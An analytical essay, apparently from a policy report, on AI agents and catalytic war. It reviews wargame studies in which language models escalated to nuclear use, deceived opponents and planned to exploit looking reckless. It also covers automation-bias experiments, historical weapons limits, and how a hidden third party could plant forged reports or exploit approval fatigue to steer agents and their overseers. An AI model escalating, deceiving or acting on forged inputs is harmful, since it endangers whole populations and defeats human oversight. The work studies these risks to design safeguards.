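The accident rule is the closest the games come to catalytic war, because one side has to respond to an attack that the other did not intend. The models could not tell accidents from deliberate attacks, and some that had suffered an accident planned to take advantage of looking reckless. After any nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

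### What the games reward

Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear use, which has held among people since 1945, did little to restrain the models. The game's rules explain part of this. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that acted more forcefully, and a large enough lead ended the game. No one died, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take high risks.

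The deadline meant that a losing side had nothing to gain from waiting, but it did not give the models less time to think. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The study included only 21 games, so the differences between models are also uncertain, and all three companies have since released newer models.

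A military might well give an agent a goal with a deadline, such as holding a bridge until noon. GPT-5.2's results suggest that an agent that is cautious in open-ended tests could behave very differently under such an order. To find out, the military would have to test the agent with deadlines as well.

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models written scenarios and asked each to recommend one option from a short list. In the 76 crisis scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent.

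The two results are closer than they look, because one is a share of games and the other is a share of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each involved around 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it at least once. In this respect, an agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a war is more like a player in the games than a respondent to a questionnaire. The rest of the gap between the results presumably comes from other differences between the studies, mainly that the games had an opponent that hits back and rules that reward force.

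Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked the same model twice might therefore get opposite advice about the same radar tracks.

The models' answers also depended on which state they were advising. They chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference isn't necessarily an error, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when given added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Sentences like these are easy to forge, and C could put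 them in a report that A's agent will read.

### Earlier simulations and human comparisons

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues started this line of research with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations, while another model worked out the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally produced an extreme response. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. These models are now obsolete, and their results are mainly useful as evidence that the problem did not begin with one company's product.

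Few studies compare models with people who know the subject. Payne reports that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China wargame that Max Lamparth and colleagues ran in 2024. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with groups of business students in exercises on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 percent of the time in the second, after the situation had developed. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the crises went on.

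The students were not experts, and a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. But the drop in agreement suggests that testing an agent on its first move in a crisis may not show whether it can be trusted with later ones.

None of the three 2026 studies included a hidden third party. Payne's players deceived each other, but each knew who the other was, and Payne lists crises with more than two parties as future work. The experiment most relevant to catalytic war would give a model a mix of real reports and forgeries chosen by a hidden third party, and measure how often the model recommends attacking the innocent state. The experiment would be inexpensive, and a military should run it before connecting an agent to weapons.

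### People checking a machine

Replacing the model with a person, or having a person approve its decisions, introduces automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines this as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system.

The largest military test is by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. (This is Lauren Kahn, not the strategist Herman Kahn.) They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 seconds in easier rounds and 7 in harder ones to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

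Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's knowledge and experience of AI. People with the least switched their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who knew a little and 16 percent for those who knew the most. The differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. But the result suggests that a short course on AI could make an approving officer more trusting without making them better at finding errors.

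Military training may make people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of that advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. The rates were about 8 and 18 percent when counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences between the groups.

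Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably exaggerates distrust, because the number of rounds they counted suggests that it includes people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. It therefore may not show that distrust is a bigger problem than trust.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told 135 participants that they were directing drone strikes. The participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which mark had appeared on one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent, barely above chance. They had no time limit for deciding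 and had been reminded that mistakes could kill children.

The cadets were better trained than the participants in the drone experiment, and in the easier rounds they could also check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. The drone participants had only their memory of a picture they could no longer see. An officer who reads only an agent's summary is in much the same position.

Time pressure itself has a smaller and less certain effect. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether they belonged to the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a system they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again. They changed their answers on about 18 percent of trials when they had seen the faces for 2 seconds, and on about 15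 percent when they had seen them for 10.

When the system was wrong, it led many people to abandon a correct answer. Their accuracy on these trials fell by 44 percent after a 2-second view and by 31 percent after a 10-second view. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, since the system made only two errors at each viewing time. The longer view raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 77.6 percent to 79.8 percent.

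### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The screen showed one missile launch from the United States, then four more within minutes. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Tensions were high that month because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September.

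The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. About five minutes after the first alarm, he told them it was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not yet trust the satellites, and colleagues watching their optical images had seen no launch. Ground radars could not have detected any missiles that early, so he had to wait for them to confirm that he was right. He later said his odds of being right had been about even. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

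Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he said, so the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is overstated. He did stop a false warning from reaching leaders as a confirmed one. He judged it against his knowledge of how a real attack would probably begin, which was not in the data. An agent could have the same knowledge, but its designers would have to make sure it gave that knowledge enough weight when a sensor reported high confidence.

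The outcome can also depend on who is on duty. Petrov had trained as an engineer and thought that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date. C could also learn from Petrov's reasoning and fake two hundred missiles, knowing that five would look suspicious.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter. The cruiser was already fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off at 10:17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's radar soon picked up the airliner, and a sailor reported a transponder code that suggested a military aircraft. He had probably received the code from another plane at the airport.

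The ship sent radio warnings on military and civilian frequencies. The airliner could not receive the military ones, and its crew did not respond to the others. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and a sailor looked for the flight in a timetable but missed it. The captain, Will Rogers, told his superior in Bahrain that he meant to fire if the aircraft came within 20 miles, and the superior agreed. Rogers continued to hold fire after it came within that range. At 10:24 the ship launched two missiles and brought the airliner down.

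The US Navy estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. In that time, crew members told him the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, but the recordings show it was climbing steadily and sending a civilian code.

The recordings show that the ship's combat system had the aircraft's correct altitude and code but did not label it an airliner, and that the crew had to interpret the readings in the middle of a battle. This supports a narrower claim than the one made by Kahn and colleagues, who cite the incident as a case in which the system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The crew still made the error, and a machine that compared successive altitudes would not have made it.

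The superior knew only what the ship had told him, so his approval added no new information. The extra miles didn't help either, because nobody used them to check the altitude again.

### A launcher near Tehran

Before dawn on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for a counterattack, but did not close its airspace. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran at 06:12 with 176 people on board.

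Iran's official report gives the following account. The crew of an air-defence launcher had moved it and failed to realign its radar, so the directions the radar showed were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator noticed it just before 06:14 and tried to report it to his command centre about 25 seconds later, but the message did not get through. About 35 seconds after that, having received no reply, he decided it was a threat and fired. He fired again half a minute later, and everyone on board died.

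Iran's rules barred the launcher's operator from firing without an order if he could not reach the command centre. This was the safe default on paper, but nothing in the launcher enforced it. If the launcher had needed a code from the command centre, he could not have fired. An AI agent that needed a key and did not have it could not fire either.

Canada, which lost many citizens and residents in the crash, complained that Iran gave too little evidence for this account, so the exact sequence is less certain than the times suggest. If the account is right, it undermines the idea that putting a human in the loop is enough. The operator was that human, and he did what designers fear an agent will do when its link fails. The case also shows how badly people can judge the danger of waiting. An Iranian commander said afterwards that the operator had ten seconds to decide, but no missile was coming,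 so he had no real deadline.

### When approval is a real check

Much of this record supports the case for automation. People have misread altitudes, broken rules and followed random advice. In the face-matching experiment, the system alone was right 92 percent of the time, while people using it averaged 79 percent, because they overruled many of its correct answers and missed some of its mistakes. If a well-tested machine makes fewer errors than an officer, requiring the officer's approval may only introduce more of them.

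An officer who makes an agent's strike decisions less accurate overall can still be worth having if mistaken strikes are much worse than late ones. Suppose an agent asks to strike 100 targets and is right about 92. Without an officer, it hits eight wrong targets. An officer who stops three of the bad strikes but mistakenly delays 15 good ones lowers the share of correct decisions from 92 to 80 percent. But if a late strike counts as one unit of loss and a mistaken strike as ten, the officer also lowers the total loss from 80 units to 65. These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the conclusion. If the officer stopped only one bad strike, the loss would rise to 85 units and the agent should act alone.

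A test score also covers only the cases in the test, and C will look for a case that was not included. A system that is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary radar tracks may be wrong every time on C's forgery, at every base that uses the same software. Automated systems can also fail when no enemy is trying to deceive them. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

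The officer's advantage is therefore the chance to get information the machine doesn't have, as the duty officer in the earlier border example did by phoning the garrison.

The order in which an officer sees the evidence and the machine's recommendation may also matter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide first. A military should probably show officers the evidence before the recommendation. This would not fully prevent over-reliance, since people in both the drone and the face-matching experiments decided first and still gave up correct answers.

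Officers also have to be able to refuse a strike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If approving a strike takes one click and refusing it takes a written explanation to a general, some officers will approve strikes they doubt. Refusing should take one click too, and an officer who had reasons for a mistaken refusal should not lose their career over it.

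It is easy to overlook how the number of requests affects human approvers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that companies selling AI agents already see "approval fatigue", in which users who get too many requests start approving them without reading. An officer who spends five minutes on each request can handle only 96 in an eight-hour shift, even without a break. The Consensus also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue or to give the reviewer a harmless-looking summary. A third party trying to provoke a war between two states could exploit approval fatigue by staging dozens of trivial incidents before midnight and the important one at 04:00.

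One remedy for overloaded approvers is to send them only the requests with serious consequences, which an authority limit does if its categories are narrow enough. Another is to let strike requests wait when there are too many, and to call in more officers rather than spend less time on each request.

A military can also test whether its officers are still checking strike requests before approving them. Airport security services insert images of weapons into ordinary X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. The military could similarly insert forged strike requests into an officer's night shift, with the weapons disconnected, and count how many the officer approves.

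## Whether earlier limits on weapons survived war

A drill with forged requests can show that officers still check strikes in peacetime, but not whether a government will keep the rule requiring those checks once its cities are under attack. No country has fought a long war under a ban on AI agents starting strikes on other states, so the evidence has to come from older limits that governments accepted in calmer times.

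### The rule on sinking merchant ships

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed submarines but barred them from sinking a merchant ship until they had put its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another vessel was close enough, given the weather. The protection lapsed if the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. The major naval powers reaffirmed the rule in a 1936 protocol. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties to the protocol.

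Obeying the law was dangerous because a submarine's main protection is staying hidden. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, describes what happened when the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* in December 1939. The captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required, but a German aircraft appeared and chased the submarine off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the captain could lawfully have torpedoed it from under water.

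Germany had broken the rule on the first day of its war with Britain. Hitler wanted to avoid provoking Britain and America, and his submarines sailed with clear orders to obey the treaty. But on the evening of 3 September 1939 a young captain, whom Legro calls Joseph Lemp, sank the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Lemp said the ship had been zigzagging without lights, which was untrue. Hitler and the head of the navy at first refused to believe that a German submarine was responsible. German newspapers later accused Churchill of sinking the liner to draw America into the war, which, if true, would have been an attempt at catalysis.

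Britain believed the sinking was deliberate and adopted defensive measures, some of which strained the treaty. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked for a free hand. A German naval staff paper that September proposed silently approving attacks on darkened ships in waters where only British vessels sailed, provided the captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. By October, Germany was largely attacking British merchant ships without restriction, and Britain adopted the same practice against Germany the next spring.

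The United States dropped the rule faster. At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered "Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare" against Japan, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, says that Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, had already issued a similar order two hours after the first Japanese strike, without consulting anyone.

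Hart could do so because he already knew what Stark wanted. Stark expected the State Department to refuse, so he avoided raising the matter before the war. He sent Hart a letter and had an officer brief him in Manila. No known document shows that the country's political leaders took part in the decision, according to *Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup and Holwitt, 2010), a review of Holwitt's history of the order. American captains had trained under the treaty, and many believed that other navies would hunt them down as pirates if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. They had therefore worked out few of the tactics they would need, but this didn't delay the order.

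After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the 1936 protocol, but it based no part of his sentence on those breaches. The judgment, which PHDN reproduces, cites a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak and Admiral Nimitz's statement that America had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

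A ban on AI agents starting strikes could fail the same way. A service chief who expects to need the agents could prepare the order in peacetime, tell the right commander privately, and leave the diplomats to find out afterwards.

### Gas on the battlefields of Europe

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war, though many states reserved the right to use it in retaliation. Britain and Germany exchanged pledges at the start of the Second World War not to use gas first. Each expected the other to break its pledge and kept large stocks of gas. Neither used it in battle against the other, even in 1945, when the German state was collapsing and had little left to protect.

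The restraint on using gas was limited. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps, so moral revulsion cannot explain why it did not use gas on the battlefield.

Legro shows that the armies had excuses to use gas. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas, causing several German casualties, some of them fatal. German commanders assumed, correctly, that Poland's high command had not ordered it. General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident for propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units sent five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, but otherwise ignored the matter.

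The Allies behaved in the same way at Bari, in southern Italy, in December 1943. A German bomb hit an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Gas spread through the harbour and over the town, and about 1,000 civilians died in the raid along with soldiers, many of them from the poisoned air and water. The Allies censored the news. When they could no longer keep the secret, they prepared a statement that their policy was still not to use gas first. At Anzio, a German shell hit an Allied depot and released gas that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told the German commander that it was an accident. The German commander believed him, although he would have been at a serious disadvantage if this had been a lie.

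### Fear of retaliation or military culture

The obvious explanation is fear of retaliation, since each side could have answered gas with gas. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would do so if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Ethiopia and China could not retaliate in kind. The explanation fits the pattern well, because armies used gas on the battlefield only against opponents who lacked that ability.

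Fear of retaliation cannot explain every case of restraint, though. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, in *The Culture of National Security*, point out that the United States did not use gas against Japan, which could not threaten to reply in kind. British behaviour is also hard to explain by fear alone. In 1942 the army chose to overlook Japan's use of gas in China because a gas war might have spread to India, which was vulnerable. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence that Japan had used gas.

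Legro offers an alternative explanation, military culture, which he defines as the beliefs within an armed service about the right way to fight. An army that dislikes a weapon will treat an enemy's use of it as a mistake, keep the incident quiet and discourage anyone who wants to exploit it. Gas suited neither Britain nor Germany. The British artillery officers responsible for gas cared more about their horses, and the Royal Air Force didn't want to give up bomber space for it. Germany planned to win through fast advances, and gas would have clogged its supply lines and slowed its own troops.

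Limits on bombing did not survive the Second World War. The Royal Air Force had believed since the First World War that bombers could break an enemy's will, while the German air force existed mostly to support the army. When British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach in May 1940, possibly by mistake, Germany did not retaliate. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, although there were good reasons to suspect an accident, and about 100 bombers set off for Berlin. He had already asked in July about being ready to bomb Berlin from 1 September.

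Legro applies four theories to seven cases and finds that culture predicts all seven correctly. The older view that armed forces always push for escalation gets three right. One of the other theories traces escalation to the confusion of battle and the other to the fear of being struck first, and each gets two right. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the cases come from only two countries and Legro knew the outcomes beforehand. Culture is also hard to separate from good judgment, since a general who rejects gas because it would slow his tanks may be right that it would.

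Fear helps explain why governments wanted restraint, but culture better explains why restraint survived Jaslo and Bari, when someone could easily have claimed that the enemy had already broken the rule.

A third party trying to start a catalytic war in 1939 by staging a gas attack on the German army would probably have failed, because German officers were looking for reasons not to believe it. The third party would have had a much better chance by bombing London. Today's armed forces are building themselves around drones, cyber operations and AI, so their officers will be ready to respond to a provocation that calls for a reply with them.

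Legro also finds that the two navies' mistakes reflected their training. Germany's first mistake was to sink a liner. Britain's first was to sink one of its own submarines, because British crews had practised hunting submarines. An agent trained on thousands of simulated engagements could acquire a similar bias towards seeing targets.

### Eisenhower's permission in advance

A Soviet attack could have killed President Eisenhower or cut his communications before he could order a nuclear response, so in May 1957 he approved guidelines for pre-delegation, which is advance permission to act under stated conditions without asking again. A draft from that February, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and to necessary military targets. It also required them to report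 any use to the president immediately.

Turning the guidelines into instructions took until late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reports that the instructions gave a few senior commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe, authority to use nuclear weapons. They could act if the Soviet Union or China launched a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad, but not in response to border skirmishes. This authority ended as soon as someone could reach the president or his successor.

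Eisenhower read the drafts closely. He said that letting a local commander decide would be "getting pretty far out", and he tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". A third party poses almost exactly this danger to an AI agent. Eisenhower restricted the permission to people he trusted. Only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and he wanted a senior official to meet them to make sure they understood the rules the same way.

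The instructions still left a large gap because they did not clearly distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. An overwhelming conventional attack on American troops in Germany could therefore justify a nuclear reply.

The permission gave commanders the most freedom where the consequences seemed least serious. In a 1964 summary for President Johnson published by the National Security Archive, his adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote that commanders could act without consulting the president only against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or at sea, such as incoming bombers. In other cases they had to "make every effort" to reach him. If the Soviets attacked only American forces overseas, commanders could not automatically strike Soviet territory. This is roughly the distinction between shooting down a rocket and bombing its launcher across the border.

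Kennedy left the instructions in place without formally reapproving them. Johnson approved a simplified version in March 1964 and changed them substantially in October 1968. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr 2012) reports that the old orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, regardless of which country had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the old arrangement "dangerous." The defense secretary, Clark Clifford, recommended three major changes at a meeting whose record the National Security Archive has published. The changes allowed commanders to limit the response, direct it at one country only, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

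The orders suited C well because they fixed the targets of retaliation before any attack took place. Any attack that killed the president and looked like the start of a war could have set off a nuclear strike on two countries, and the orders did not require commanders to find out who was responsible. As far as anyone knows, no third party tried to exploit this, perhaps because the orders were secret.

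The secrecy is also troubling because for more than 20 years the public, and quite possibly Moscow, believed in a stricter limit than the real one. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that pre-delegated authority existed. The first published references to it appeared in the early 1980s, and the details emerged only around the turn of the century. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, sources said in 1998 that some elements of pre-delegation still existed.

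### Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet Union's solution to the same problem, is less well documented. Most of what outsiders know comes from Bruce Blair, who described the system publicly in 1993; Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it; and later interviews by the journalist David Hoffman.

Accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system agree on its main parts. The Soviets tested it in 1984 and put it into service in 1985. It included rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast launch orders to the missile forces as they flew. The rockets could be fired only if the leadership had switched the system on during a crisis, its sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and its links to the General Staff had gone dead. A small crew in a deep bunker would then make the final decision.

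Some Russian accounts say Perimeter could launch without the crew, but Hoffman's sources said that designers considered such a version and the leadership rejected it. Outsiders also don't know how much of the system Russia has rebuilt. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, taunted Donald Trump with an allusion to the "Dead Hand" during a public quarrel in July 2025, but he revealed nothing about how the system works.

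Yarynich thought Perimeter made the world safer. A leader who trusted it had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow even if he waited and the warning proved real. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Perimeter being hard to trigger falsely. C would have had to fake nuclear explosions on several types of sensor, cut the links to Moscow and persuade the crew, all during a crisis in which the leadership had already turned the system on. An agent that strikes when a radar track and an intercepted message agree is far easier to trigger.

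### Drones that lose their link

The war in Ukraine shows which decisions armed forces hand over to software when delay puts them at a disadvantage. Pilots steer most small attack drones by video link, and jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. Both sides have therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen, such as a vehicle, and flies the drone the rest of the way without a signal. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

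The gain was so large that a rule requiring pilots to steer all the way to the target would not have lasted long. But the pilot still chooses the target and decides to attack, and hands only the steering over to the software. The software can make mistakes, such as losing a tank behind smoke and locking on to a tractor, but it does not decide whom Ukraine is fighting.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 is a harder case, since it was a strategic action by any definition. The Ukrainian security service used 117 drones, launched from trucks hidden inside Russia, to attack bases that held nuclear-capable bombers. The service said pilots flew the drones and software took over on planned routes when the signal failed. President Zelenskyy oversaw the operation, which took about 18 months to prepare. People had therefore chosen the country, the bases and the aircraft long before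 any drone lost contact.

Russia may have delegated more. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets on its own. The claim comes from Russia's enemy and rests largely on captured parts, which don't show how Russian units use the drone. If the claim is correct, a Russian officer chooses where to send the drone and its software chooses what to hit.

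### Ten thousand targets in Iran

In the American campaign against Iran in 2026, the problem was the volume of targets rather than jamming. The president ordered the war and commanders approved the strikes. AI systems sorted intelligence, tracked possible targets and helped staff prioritize them. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that people always made the final decision on what to strike. Outsiders cannot check how much thought went into each decision.

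A large headquarters could have enough officers to check every target properly, though the pace of strikes is sometimes treated as proof that nobody could have. Ten thousand targets in four weeks is about 357 a day, or one every four minutes. Four officers a day could have covered them all at five minutes per target, and about 45 could have done so at an hour per target. The first nights of a war are much busier than the average, but even so, a military doesn't have to approve strikes without looking. If officers did so in Iran, it was because their commanders had assigned too few people or too little time.

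In both wars, people decided whether to attack another state and delegated tasks that came after that decision. This is encouraging for a limit on starting strikes, but it is only two wars, and most of the evidence comes from the governments involved. Neither war shows what a government would do if it feared losing its forces in the first ten minutes.

### Conditions for a limit to last

The table compares the two wartime limits with a ban on agents beginning cross-border strikes.

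| Condition | Submarine rule | Gas on European battlefields | Ban on agents beginning cross-border strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military gain from breaking it | Large | Small for fast-moving armies | Small for most first strikes, larger in cyber operations and against mobile launchers |
| Visibility of a breach | High, but captains could plead a mistake | High | Very low |
| Fear of the reply | Weak, especially for America against Japan | Strong between Britain and Germany | Uncertain |
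| Technical locks | None | None | Possible |
| Clarity of the line | Detailed, with exceptions | Simple | Depends on the wording |

Whether a limit survives war probably depends most on how much a country gains by breaking it. The submarine rule took away the submarine's main advantage, while the German army lost very little by giving up gas. A country usually loses little by making its agents wait for approval before striking first at a country it is at peace with, so the ban resembles the gas limit in peacetime, when catalytic war is most likely to begin. Once A and B are fighting, A has more to lose by waiting and will want its agents to hit B's launchers without asking.

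A ban that treats every foreign target alike may therefore fail completely in the first week of a war. It would be more likely to last if A could relax it for a declared enemy within a defined area and keep it for everyone else. Johnson's 1968 revision made a similar distinction by stopping commanders from automatically attacking China for something the Soviet Union had done. Under such a ban, an agent fighting B would still need a person's approval before acting against a third country's radar, however fast the fighting became. C could still use forged evidence to make an existing war worse, but would find it harder to bring in another country.

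The ban's greatest weakness is that violations are hard to detect. Gas attacks cause visible injuries and the sinking of a liner has witnesses, but a state can delegate authority to an agent without any outward sign. Eisenhower's instructions stayed secret for more than two decades, even though several commanders knew about them. The mere suspicion that a rival has delegated authority could therefore restart the race to delegate.

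States also have less reason to fear retaliation when breaches are hard to detect. A state can't retaliate for a breach it hasn't noticed, and the natural response, delegating authority to its own agents, is less frightening than a mustard gas attack. A government might fear its own agent more than its rival's response. Eisenhower worried less about what Moscow would do if it learned of his instructions than about an American commander misusing them. A state that takes seriously the chance of being tricked into the wrong war has a selfish reason to keep the ban, whatever its rival does.

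Technical locks offer the clearest improvement on past limits. One radio message ended American compliance with the submarine rule, because nothing on board stopped a captain from firing. If an agent's weapons need a key that only a named officer can issue, as nuclear weapons with coded locks do, a government must change the equipment or distribute keys to abandon the limit. It can still do either, but several people would have to take part, and they would have more time to object than Hart's staff had.

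Precise wording makes a breach of a limit easier to recognise, but it does little to make the limit easier to obey. Schelling observed that "no gas" works as a limit because everybody understands it, whereas "some gas" would raise questions about how much, where and against whom. A ban on AI agents striking another state without a named person's approval comes fairly close to that simplicity, while a ban on autonomous "major military actions" does not. Yet the submarine rule even defined what counted as a place of safety, and the United States still abandoned it within hours of entering the war.

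Legro's work suggests adding military culture to these conditions. An officer corps that admires quick kills will look for ways around an approval rule, while one that promotes people who stopped a bad strike will defend the rule when politicians waver. Legro recommends that civilian experts with authority from the top of government review operational plans, which show what a service really intends to do. Such a reviewer might have found Stark's letter in 1941.

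### Weapons and decision procedures

Limits on submarines and gas may be poor guides to limits on an agent's authority, because they restrict weapons rather than who makes a decision. People can hate a weapon, count its stocks and recognise its effects on a body. Few people feel strongly about an approval procedure, and a ministry can rewrite one quickly.

The objection is right about gas, so the gas case should be less reassuring, but it is mostly wrong about submarines. The London rule let submarines sink merchant ships but regulated what the captain had to do first, so it was a procedure required before an attack, much like a human authorization. Eisenhower's instructions dealt only with who could decide. Without the gas case, the record is worse for the proposed ban, because states abandoned the submarine procedure in wartime and, in peacetime, secretly loosened the limits on who could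 decide.

More encouragingly, pre-delegation did not keep expanding, because after nine years Johnson's advisers recommended tighter rules, and all the Joint Chiefs agreed. The armed forces had come to see an automatic response as a danger to the country. No commander ever used the authority, though they never faced a Soviet attack.

The other reason is the burden of obeying. A submarine captain who followed the London rule put the whole crew at risk each time, and training and equipment could not change that. Requiring human authorization mostly causes delay, which a military can reduce by approving specific targets before takeoff, posting more officers and keeping its communications working. If it neglects these things in peacetime, its commanders will have the same reasons to drop the authorization rule that Stark had to drop the London rule.
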